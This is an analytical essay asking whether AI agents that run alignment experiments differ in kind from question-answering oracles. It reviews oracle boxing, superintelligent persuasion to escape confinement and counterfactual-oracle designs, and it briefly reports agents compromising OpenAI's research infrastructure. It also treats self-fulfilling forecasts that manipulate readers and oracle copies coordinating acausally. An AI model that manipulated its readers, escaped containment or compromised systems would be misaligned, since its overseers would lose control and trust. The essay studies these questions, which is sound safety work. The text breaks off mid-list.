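# Does an AI that runs alignment experiments differ in kind from one that only answers questions?

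## What oracles and research agents do, and what a difference in kind would be

Alignment research is the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend. Most of it now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher who suspects that a change in training will make a model more honest trains a model that way and measures the result. AI systems have started to do this work too. One system might only answer a researcher's questions, while another writes an experiment, runs it, reads the result and starts the next one. People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether running experiments creates a new kind of danger or only increases one that answering questions already posed.

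### The oracle, and how the restriction lapsed

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions". The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. The paper is about superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, which might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them. Getting the goals right had proved harder than researchers had hoped, so the paper examines limiting what the system can do instead. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

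On LessWrong's wording, an oracle has "no ability to act in the world", which implies that answering is not acting. In the 2012 definition, the words "except by" make answering an oracle's only action, so anyone who holds that answers are already actions can start from that definition.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later compared the oracle with two other types, in a chapter that contains early versions of both sides of the present dispute. As Grace (2014) summarized them for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range aims. Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, and that if you plan to confine the system tightly anyway, you may do better to ask it for blueprints than for actions. But he also held that each type could more or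 less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to control rather than in what they could ultimately do.

Nobody seems to have decided to drop the restriction to answering questions. It was first proposed for a machine that did not exist, and language models later fit it fairly well because they took in text and returned text. *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, August 2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, relied on this. It said that language models out of the box "aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue their own goals in the world, and that they don't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research. But it also anticipated systems that would "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better alignment techniques, and implementing a technique means running something. It added that many alignment tasks can be framed as coding tasks, and code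 is only text until somebody runs it. The reassurance therefore described the models of 2022, while the plan called for systems that would do more than return text.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour, and the agents were spending notably more of that effort on monitoring runs than in January. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These systems take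 actions on computers, and on July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosted its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

OpenAI is not an outlier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critical paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes handing a growing share of alignment research to AI agents as "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence. Fourteen years earlier, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had wanted to rule this out for safety's sake.

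Execution means that a system's own commands take effect, on a computer or in the world, without a person carrying them out. A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to try next. A research agent whose job is to make AI systems behave as intended is an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave that name to nine copies of its model Claude, each with the tools to run its own experiments. A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from other systems, so that people can discard whatever happens inside it.

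The view that execution is what matters has some official support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, singles out one important difference between agents and earlier generative models: "they can act, with direct effects on their environment". Its summary then moves on to precautions without arguing for this position.

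### One experiment in five arrangements

To compare oracles and research agents, we can hold the experiment fixed and vary only what the AI may do. The experiment here concerns sycophancy, the tendency of some models to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models would agree with an incorrect addition if the user did, even when they could tell it was wrong. They then fine-tuned the models, which means they gave the finished models a little extra training, using a small set of simple synthetic examples that teach a model not to let a user's opinion sway its answer. Sycophancy fell significantly, including on prompts that the training had not covered.

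AARs have since taken up the same idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in small models. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed amounted to training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The target model had two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. An experiment this small is easy to picture from start to finish.

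It also has a clear result. For each test of sycophancy, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Suppose the small model holds to the truth in 40% of test conversations before training and in 70% afterwards. It has closed 0.30 of a possible 0.60, or half the gap. A negative figure means the training made the flattery worse. Chen and colleagues combine several tests by taking the geometric mean, so a method that leaves any one test unimproved scores zero overall. They also reject methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities, because such damage can itself stop a model from flattering people.

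The five arrangements are these.

1. The AI predicts the result. A researcher describes the model and the training examples, asks how much less the model will flatter users afterwards, and gets back a number with some reasons.
2. The AI writes code that a person reads and runs. The answer is now a program that builds the training examples, fine-tunes the model and scores it. The researcher goes through the program, understands what it will do, and starts it.
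3. The AI writes code that a person runs unread. The researcher saves the file and starts it without opening it.
4. The AI runs the code itself in a sandbox. It starts the training, reads the score, changes the examples and goes again, on a machine with no connection to anything else. Afterwards someone can wipe the machine.
5. The AI runs the code with internet access and lasting credentials. It can download data and publish the trained model, and it holds passwords or access keys that go on working after the experiment is over.

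By definition, the AI is an oracle in arrangements 1 to 3 and executes programs itself in 4 and 5. But the first program could be identical in arrangements 2 to 5. If running it is more dangerous in one of them than in another, the cause must lie in the surroundings: who looked at the program, who could have refused to run it, what it could reach, and what happens next. Arrangement 3 is an awkward case because the AI has exactly the permissions of an oracle, but the person only presses a key to run the program.

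AI forecasts are not yet good enough for us to avoid the whole problem by staying at arrangement 1 and keeping AIs from running experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the details of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs (the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edit) and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time and accounted for about half the variance in the outcomes. All five underestimated large changes. When the real effect was two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2 and the worst about 0.5. These forecasts are probably much better than those of a year or so earlier, when *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reported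 that off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing at which of two research ideas would work, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace running them.

The forecasts also improve when the model can see records of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ranking of untried changes with the ranking that experiments later produced. Across five research settings, supplying past records from the same setting raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. Producing the full collection of 2,653 records took about 172,000 hours of processor time. So even an AI that only forecasts depends on experiments that a person or machine has run, and the practical choice is who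 runs them and under what conditions.

Real research agents do not fit neatly at 4 or 5 either. Anthropic's AARs each had a sandbox, but they also had a shared forum, a store for their code and a remote server that scored their ideas. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could search the web between attempts, but the operating system blocked their access to the held-out test data. A sandbox that is useful for research tends to allow some outside access, and most existing systems probably fall between 4 and 5.

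### What would count as a difference in kind

For execution to differ in kind from answering, and not just be riskier, some property must meet three conditions.

A difference in kind requires a property that every case of execution has and no answer has, so one counterexample on either side rules a property out. Speed fails this test. An agent can usually start an experiment sooner than a person would, but its job may wait in a queue for a day, and a person can run a program a second after receiving it from an oracle.

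The property must also bear on safety. Execution, by definition, means that no person carries out the command, so this property meets the condition about counterexamples without empirical evidence. That doesn't settle whether the person's absence makes anything more dangerous, which is what much of the dispute is about.

Finally, the property must not be merely a larger amount of something that answers also have. Anthropic reports that Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at a fix in one run on deception. People working from an oracle's suggestions would get through far fewer in the same time, but even an enormous difference in the number of attempts would be a difference in degree.

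A line with a few exceptions can still make a good rule if it tracks the danger well enough overall. But that is an argument from degree, so it doesn't show that these conditions for a difference in kind are too strict, even if hardly any distinction people live by would meet them.

A difference of degree can still call for caution. Two painkiller tablets and forty contain the same substance, but a pharmacist who treats the two requests alike is negligent. A gradual change can also produce a sudden one, as when cooling water freezes. With an AI that runs experiments, more speed, more attempts and more reach might likewise add up at some point to a situation that needs quite new precautions. Whether the difference is one of kind or degree determines where the precautions go. If it is one of kind, the line between answering and executing stays in the same place however capable the systems become.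 If it is one of degree, a very capable oracle may need tighter handling than a modest agent that fine-tunes a two-billion-parameter model in a sandbox.

Six properties are worth testing as candidates for the line, and they would draw it in different places.

- Having effects. Commands change things, on this view, while answers only inform. If that is right, the line falls between arrangements 3 and 4.
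- Being chosen for effects. An output can have consequences although nothing selected it for their sake. This depends on how developers trained the system, so the same arrangement could fall on either side.
- A person in between. In arrangements 1 to 3 somebody could still decline to go ahead. In 4 and 5 the command takes effect without anyone's say at that moment. The line again falls between 3 and 4.
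- Results no person has seen. When the AI in arrangement 4 adjusts its training examples and tries again, it is responding to a score that perhaps nobody has looked at. That would put the line inside arrangement 4, after the first run.
- Being understood. The researcher in arrangement 2 knows what the program will do and the researcher in arrangement 3 does not, which would split the oracle's own territory in two.
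- Being reversible. Wiping the sandbox undoes a failed experiment, whereas nobody can recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. This line would run roughly between 4 and 5, with execution on both sides of it.

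## The claim that every answer is already an action

Suppose a researcher planning the sycophancy experiment asks an AI whether a certain set of training examples will work. The AI predicts that they will close half the gap, so the researcher books a graphics processor and trains the model. The AI ran nothing, yet without its answer the training would not have happened. Anyone who thinks that execution adds little to the dangers of answering can build a general argument on cases like this:

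1. An answer is useful only if it changes what somebody believes or does.
2. A change in what somebody believes or does alters the world.
3. A system that selects outputs which alter the world is acting.
4. A useful oracle selects outputs of this sort, so it acts.

On this view, a research agent is a system that was acting already and now has more ways to do it.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of usefulness. For example, suppose training recipe A is certain to close 0.50 of the gap, while recipe B has an equal chance of closing 0.80 or 0.10. Without advice, the researcher picks A, because B averages only 0.45. With a perfectly reliable oracle, the researcher can pick B when it would close 0.80 and A otherwise, which averages 0.65. The oracle's answer is worth 0.15 of the gap, all of it from the occasions when the answer changes the researcher's choice. If B could never close more than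 0.40, no answer about B would change that choice, and the researcher would have no practical reason to ask. The researcher might still ask out of curiosity, but an answer that satisfies curiosity still changes a belief.

Premise 2 holds as long as people are part of the world, though the alteration may be very small. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is ambiguous. It could mean that a system selects an output that happens to alter the world, or that it selects the output because of how it will alter the world.

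### From helpful advice to the spinning hard drive

An early version of the argument was about confinement. Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still examine and use their results safely. Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In his example, you are locked in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and chooses the advice for that purpose, so his example already contains the stronger reading of premise 3.

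Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, examined the oracle proposal in more detail in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), much of which is a conversation with someone who keeps amending the proposal. This person first suggests that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky replies that it has to pick good answers out of a vast number of possible ones and plan how to find them. He says people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but the reply depends on a capable brain, a well-made watch and a willingness to answer. The LessWrong wiki entry argues more briefly that few of the beliefs an oracle could hold are correct, so whatever picks out the correct ones is already an optimisation process, meaning a search for options that do well by some standard.

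The proposer then suggests a solid box, so that the AI can affect the world only by talking to people. Yudkowsky answers that "human beings are not secure systems" and that people don't download security patches for their brains.

Finally the proposer wants to give the AI a goal of having no effects except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. Yudkowsky objects that no physical system is without effects. A computer's hard drive spins, and its gravity moves things outside the room by distances on the scale of a neutron. By ordinary chaotic physics, such tiny shifts can grow into large ones. Every option open to the AI then carries the infinite penalty, so the goal no longer ranks any option above any other. Making the forbidden effects very unlikely would not help, because any probability above zero gives the same result:

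(tiny probability) × (−∞) = −∞

Yudkowsky thought the condition "except by answering questions" was very hard to specify, though it sounds simple, because nothing in physics separates an answer from a machine's other effects. He did not conclude that nobody could build an oracle. He made the same complaint in 2012, when the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky argued that researchers were neglecting AI tools that only suggest plans. In his view, "just make suggestions" was also only an English phrase until somebody turned it into mathematics.

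*Thinking inside the box* faces the same difficulty. A rule against affecting the outside world has to exempt the content of the answers, or the oracle would be useless, but this exemption allows a lot of influence. Even a run of "undetermined" replies could steer people. If our researcher asks about nine training recipes and gets "undetermined" each time, the researcher may well drop all nine and try a tenth, although the oracle has asserted nothing about any of them.

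Limiting the oracle to yes and no would not stop its answers from having effects, provided that people keep asking. Somebody could extract an entire program by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. A program of ten kilobytes would take 80,000 questions. The limit would slow people down enormously, which may be valuable.

### Three meanings of "act"

These writers have at least three things in mind when they talk about an AI acting or having effects:

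- **Having physical effects.** The output, or the work of producing it, moves some matter.
- **Causing effects through a reader.** Somebody takes in the output, and then thinks or does something different.
- **Choosing an output for its effects.** If the reader had been going to react differently, the output would have been different too, even though the facts in question were the same.

Four familiar things show how far apart these meanings are.

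| | Physical effects? | Effects through a reader? | Chosen for its effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer | Yes. It takes a little heat from whatever it measures. | Yes, when somebody reads it and puts on a coat. | No. The reading follows the temperature. |
| Tide table | Yes. It is ink on paper. | Yes. Skippers decide by it when to sail. | No. The figures would be the same if every skipper stayed at home. |
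| Doctor's advice | Yes. Speech moves air. | Yes, if the patient takes the tablets. | Often. The doctor words it so that the patient will take them. |
| Forged memo | Yes. It is also ink on paper. | Yes, if somebody believes it. | Yes. The forger writes whatever will get the reader to do what the forger wants. |

If acting means having physical effects, everything acts. An oracle acts while it is computing, before it answers, and so does a desk fan, which moves far more air than a hard drive. The claim that every answer is an action is then true but useless, because it gives nobody a reason to treat an oracle differently from a fan. This meaning ignores whether somebody chose the computation for its physical effects. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* recalled that programmers could once make large hard drives inch across the floor, and would even race them. Drives doing ordinary work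 presumably shook too, but programmers picked the racing drives' instructions for the movement they would cause.

A more natural meaning of "action" is causing effects through a reader, and some researchers define it to include this. *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) counts "informative actions", which change what a person knows, among the actions of an AI agent. A system that sorts documents into classes has acted if it tells somebody the result. Sorting them without telling anyone, or merely reaching a decision, is not an action, because it changes only the system's internal state. By this standard, an oracle acts whenever it tells someone something new. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called an oracle's advice its actuator, the robotics term for a part, such as a motor, that lets a machine move things.

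But a tide table also has effects through its readers. A misprint can ground a ship, so a careful publisher checks the figures, but nobody takes precautions against the table having harmful intentions. If an oracle acts only as a tide table does, it needs only the precautions that suit a reference book, such as checking for errors and warning people not to rely on it too much.

People who worry about superintelligent oracles are instead concerned with outputs chosen for their effects. Vinge's prisoner picks advice that will open the door, and Yudkowsky's box fails because a superintelligence might find the words that get a person to open it. The alarming version of the argument therefore needs this meaning in premise 3.

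Doctors and forgers both choose words for their effects, so the practice isn't sinister in itself. A good doctor also keeps to the truth and wants what the patient would want, while a forger does neither. You often can't tell from an output whether it was chosen for its effects. Suppose a harbour office prints every depth a foot too shallow to keep careless skippers off the sandbank. The table looks the same as before, but a skipper who needs the true depth will get the wrong one.

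This meaning also doesn't require anything like a human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual human case as a person pursuing a goal after weighing the options, and being directly aware of doing so. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. The test proposed here is only whether a different reaction would have led to a different output, so an AI could pass it without being aware of anything.

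### Where the reader enters the rule

Yudkowsky's demand for mathematics helps to show when an oracle would pass this test. "Give useful answers" could stand for any of three rules, which differ in what the oracle maximises:

accuracy rule: the probability that the answer is correct, given the question and the data

understanding rule: the expected match between what the reader will believe after the answer and the facts

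outcome rule: the expected value of the world after the reader has received the answer

The accuracy rule doesn't depend on who the reader is, so an oracle that followed it would give a cautious researcher and a reckless one the same forecast of the sycophancy experiment. It would still be selecting an answer in the sense that LessWrong's entry describes, but it would select for how well the answer matches the facts, as someone computing a tide table does. The exception is a question whose true answer depends on what people do after hearing it, as with self-fulfilling predictions.

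The understanding rule is roughly what Yudkowsky arrived at in 2012, when he tried to define more formally what it means to show a plan to a user. An oracle that followed it would choose between explanations by their effects on a particular person's mind. It might leave out a true detail because that person would misunderstand it. The rule sounds harmless because it describes what a good teacher does.

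The outcome rule goes further. Yudkowsky pointed out that an oracle that scores answers by how well things turn out might tell you something false, because acting on the falsehood would bring about the result it rates highest. If it scores answers by how happy you end up, it could score well by persuading you to take drugs.

So premise 3 is true of some possible oracles and false of others, even though they all have the same permissions and return the same kind of text. The fact that an oracle answers questions implies that it acts only when combined with a claim about how it picks its answers, and that claim has to be established separately for each system.

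Yudkowsky also argues that even a system that aims only at correct answers has reasons to gather information and improve its own code, and that a crude version might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that are quick to answer. These are serious worries about superintelligence, but a system that did such things would no longer be an oracle, because it would be doing more than answering. They are reasons to doubt that a system would stay restricted to answering, but they don't settle whether an answer given within that restriction is an action.

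### Describing a deed by its results

One philosophical defense of the argument does not depend on how the system chose its answer. In a 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a person who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson held that these are four descriptions of one action. By the same reasoning, an oracle that prints a forecast also informs the researcher and gets a model trained. If these are descriptions of one event, the argument does not seem to need a further step from answering to acting.

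The philosopher J. L. Austin made a similar observation in his lectures *How To Do Things with Words*. We can correctly say that a man moved his finger, pulled the trigger, fired a gun or shot the donkey, because we can include as many of the consequences as we like in our description of what he did. Austin even allows that, in the nursery story of the old woman whose pig would not go over a stile, we could in the last resort say that the cat got the pig over, though it acted through a chain of other creatures. If credit can extend that far, it is unsurprising that an oracle can get credit for a training run.

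Austin also distinguished what people do in speaking from what they bring about by speaking. Warning somebody is an example of the first, which he called an illocutionary act. Deterring or convincing somebody is an example of the second, a perlocutionary act. In the right circumstances, almost any utterance can have perlocutionary effects, "with or without calculation". You may deter me from a plan just by innocently telling me what its consequences would be. Austin adds that straightforward information almost always affects what people do, and that these effects don't stop a statement from being true or false.

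So Austin supports the claim that answers do things, and Davidson lets us describe an answer by what it leads to. Neither closes the gap in premise 3. Davidson's person alerts the prowler unintentionally, and "with or without calculation" covers both the tide table and the forged memo. Describing an output by its results shows what happened, but not whether the system would have produced something else if that output had been going to have different results.

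Austin also offers some support to people who think execution is a real break. He observes that moving a finger and the trigger's moving are events of much the same sort, whereas the consequences of saying something are not normally further sayings. He therefore finds "a sort of regular natural break in the chain" between an utterance and its consequences. He adds in a footnote that words cause things in a fundamentally different sense from physical pressure, because they work through the conventions of language and one person's influence on another.

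Only part of this separates an oracle from a research agent. A language model that runs experiments also produces text, which other software carries out, and when a command deletes a file, the deletion isn't more text either. The fact that both systems only produce text doesn't show that they are equally dangerous. Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature", and similar reasoning would imply that a language model never does more than produce text, with the rest up to whatever receives it. Colin McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, gives a reason to distrust this kind of reduction. Somebody who is paralysed can try to move an arm and fail, so the body is part of nature too, and by Davidson's reasoning we never do more than try. An answer still has to work through another person, unlike a command, and this is the part of Austin's break that separates the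 two systems.

### Why execution may still need more

If an oracle's answers are actions, they need precautions, but execution may still need further ones, because two actions can call for different treatment. A hospital has good reason to check both a doctor's recommendation of a medicine and the injection of it, but the injection also needs a clean needle. Serafini and colleagues count informing somebody as an action but list it separately from physical actions such as moving a robot or buying shares.

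The reply to the claim that every answer is already an action depends on which of the three meanings of acting is used. If acting means having physical effects, the conclusion is too broad to guide any precaution. If it means causing effects through a reader, execution is different by definition, since it needs no reader. If it means choosing outputs for their effects, it doesn't separate answering from executing. A backup program that copies files every night executes commands without choosing any of them for their effects, while an oracle that followed the outcome rule would choose every answer for its effects.

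The argument does, however, rule out the simplest candidate for a difference in kind, which was that commands have effects while answers only inform. The backup program and the outcome-driven oracle also show that whether an output was chosen for its effects cannot separate all execution from all answering, however much that matters to safety. But the premises leave open whether somebody could have refused to go ahead and whether the results can be undone.

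Someone who accepts all this could still say that the further precautions would be pointless. If a superintelligent oracle can talk people into anything, a person who has to carry out its suggestions is no more of an obstacle than the software that carries out an agent's commands. That may be true of a sufficiently persuasive system, but how well people resist persuasion will vary with the system and the person. To compromise OpenAI's research infrastructure as the agents did, an oracle would have had to get an employee to do it, which seems much harder for any system less persuasive than the one Yudkowsky was imagining.

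Yudkowsky himself treated the value of restricting an AI to answering questions as a matter of degree. In a comment on his 2008 essay, a reader asked whether making the first safe superintelligence an oracle might add "another two bits of safety" to the fifty that a sound theory would provide. Taken literally, each bit halves the risk, so two bits would cut it to a quarter. Yudkowsky replied that he reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would add.

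## Whether answers are chosen for their effects on the reader

On most questions, the answers of an oracle that follows the accuracy rule don't affect what they predict, much as a tide table doesn't affect the tides. But some questions are about things that readers can change. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast that becomes true, or more accurate, because people hear it is a self-fulfilling prediction. An oracle can raise its accuracy by making such predictions, so the accuracy rule can favour answers that influence what readers do, even though it doesn't mention readers.

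Whether an oracle chooses answers for their effects on the reader depends on how developers reward it and on who sees the answers. Developers can diagram both before they build the system.

### Motive and means in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows a decision, the reward that depends on it, and whatever else in the world matters to either. An arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use these drawings to define incentives without any claim about what a system feels or wants. A system has an incentive to influence some item X if control over X would let it expect more reward:

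best expected reward with control of X > best expected reward without it

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when you can follow the arrows from X to the reward after deleting any arrows that bring the system information it has no use for.

The running example is a program that recommends how much to eat and gets its reward from the user's fitness. The program sees a step count, which depends on how active the user is. Activity also affects fitness directly, so the program would benefit from controlling activity, as well as from a more accurate step counter. Suppose the program also receives an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count. The estimate adds nothing to the count, so its arrow is removed from the diagram, and the program would gain nothing by altering the estimate. Seeing dirty gym clothes would tell the program something about the user's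 activity, but making the clothes dirty would not make the user fitter.

For a question-answering system, the diagram has four items: the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The reward depends on the other three, because it depends on whether the answer to that question turns out to be correct. The two arrows that matter here are these:

- **World → reward.** The system would score better if the world came to match its answer. This is the motive.
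- **Answer → world.** People read the answer and act on it. This is the means.

A system can gain by choosing an answer for its effect on the world only if its score depends on some part of the world and its answer can change that part. A question about tides fails the second condition, because the answer doesn't change the height of the water.

The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but its size depends on numbers the diagram leaves out. The diagram also describes the best a system could do, whereas a trained system may never have found the answers that would exploit the incentive.

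### A bank run in numbers

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast p that a certain bank will suffer a run, where p lies between 0 and 1. Depositors read the paper, and as a result:

chance of a run = 0.08 + 0.9p

Silence has the same effect as a forecast of 0. The developers reward the oracle for keeping its squared error low. The error is (1 − p)² if a run happens and p² if it doesn't, so the oracle can expect:

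expected error = chance × (1 − p)² + (1 − chance) × p²

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | 0.152 | 0.134 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The best forecast for the oracle is 1. (The expected error is 0.08 + 0.74p − 0.8p², which rises and then falls, so the minimum is at one end. The error is 0.08 at p = 0 and 0.02 at p = 1.) By announcing that a run is certain, the oracle raises the chance of one from 8% to 98%. It can choose this forecast without aiming to harm the bank, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to forecast well and this forecast makes a run nearly certain.

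Only a forecast of 0.8 is self-consistent, meaning that it matches the chance it produces, and it has the worst score in the table. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. When they do, that guarantee no longer holds. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under every strictly proper rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast isn't self-consistent, even though exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme.

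If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as you like. But those rules have to penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on one might be careless where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on the forecast's influence. In simulations with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

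Self-consistency would not have saved the bank anyway, since the honest forecast of 80% still causes a run four times in five. Oesterheld and colleagues give another bank-run example in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. An honest oracle could announce any of them, so something other than honesty has to determine which one it announces.

They also consider training that never rewards a forecast for changing the outcome. Developers collect outcomes while the old forecast is public, fit a new forecast to those outcomes as if the new forecast couldn't change them, and repeat. For our bank, starting from a forecast of 0, the successive forecasts would be 8%, 15.2% and 21.7%, rising gradually towards 80%. The oracle never gains by frightening depositors, and each new forecast accurately reflects the alarm that the last one caused, but the bank probably still fails. So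 forecasts can influence readers even when the oracle has no incentive to do so, and somebody still has to ask whether publishing is wise.

### Taking away the motive, or narrowing the means

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for oracles that are meant to be safe however intelligent the oracle is. It assumes that at least one possible output would persuade people to release the oracle, which would bring it the greatest possible reward.

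The first is the counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows.

1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random event, which is usually unlikely, decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
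4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, with E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise:

reward = E × accuracy score

Everitt and colleagues use their diagram to explain why this works. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so there is no arrow from world to reward. The arrow from answer to world is missing when nobody reads it. In either case, the oracle can't raise its reward by using its answer to change the world. Its best answer to the question about the bank is therefore 8%, the chance of a run if no one sees a forecast.

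This depends on conditions that are easy to break. The automatic grader must be tamper-proof. People must also accept losing an answer, because if they ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first oracle's best forecast is for a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. The question must be precise enough for a machine to grade, and it must be about something that will actually happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

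The design also makes published forecasts somewhat less accurate. When the newspaper prints 8%, the real chance becomes 15.2%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was going to earn 6 and the published forecast was 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

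Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, still lets answers affect the world and bases the oracle's reward on the results, but it restricts which answers the oracle can give. People draw up a list of permitted answers that they believe are harmless. The oracle picks one, and they read it, act on it, and reward the oracle according to what happens.

The oracle's reward must depend on only one answer at a time, or a series of harmless answers might add up to a harmful message. For the same reason, people who split a question between two oracles must check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they can't check the first 5 bits until they have all 10, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and both could earn a reward.

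The question should also be one where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Our bank example fails this test even if the oracle can say only yes or no. If "yes" affects readers as a forecast of 1 would, and "no" as a forecast of 0 would, then "yes" will prove right 98% of the time and "no" 92%. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore do better to say "yes" and start a run. So the low-bandwidth oracle still chooses answers partly for their effects on readers, and its safety depends on how well the people who compiled its list of answers judged what each one might do.

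### Goals that fit the same training data

So far we have assumed that the oracle maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down, but a trained system might have picked up another goal that gave the same results during training. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records. Its forecasts had no effect on those records, so several goals would have given the same results in training but would lead to different answers once people began to act on the forecasts.

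The oracle could forecast either the real world, which includes its answer, or a world where nobody hears the answer. The choice may change the forecast greatly, as in our bank example, where the two forecasts were 100% and 8%.

Oracles can also differ in how far ahead they look. A short-sighted, or myopic, oracle tries only to get its present answer right. An oracle that cares about its total accuracy might give a poor answer now if that would bring it many easy questions later. Both would have done equally well on the records, because no answer there affected which question came next.

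The third concerns what the oracle counts as an effect of its answer. An oracle that reasons causally counts only what the answer brings about, while one that reasons acausally also counts what the answer indicates about other systems that reason in the same way. If many copies of a short-sighted oracle are answering questions, each might sacrifice a little accuracy to make the others' questions easier, because if it does so, the others are probably doing the same. Each copy optimizes only its own answer but may still end up more accurate, so acausal reasoning can undo the protection that short-sightedness gives.

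Rubi and Johannes think training may tend to produce oracles that simply report their probability estimates, because an oracle has to make those estimates anyway and searching for the report that would score best is extra work. They also find it plausible that oracles are short-sighted by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely or to check for it.

They also point out a problem that doesn't come from a mistaken goal. Suppose two companies each have a perfect counterfactual oracle and both ask about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's. In our bank example, if either forecast alone would sway depositors as much as both together, the only forecast the two oracles can agree on is 80%. That prediction is again self-fulfilling, even though neither oracle could gain by influencing its own readers.

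### Forecasts that nobody needs to read

The counterfactual oracle suggests a better candidate for a difference in kind than any claim about whether answers have effects. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers can grade a forecast that nobody reads, by waiting to see what happens.
2. They can therefore train a forecaster without ever rewarding it for influencing anything.
3. An experiment yields nothing to grade until somebody or something runs it.
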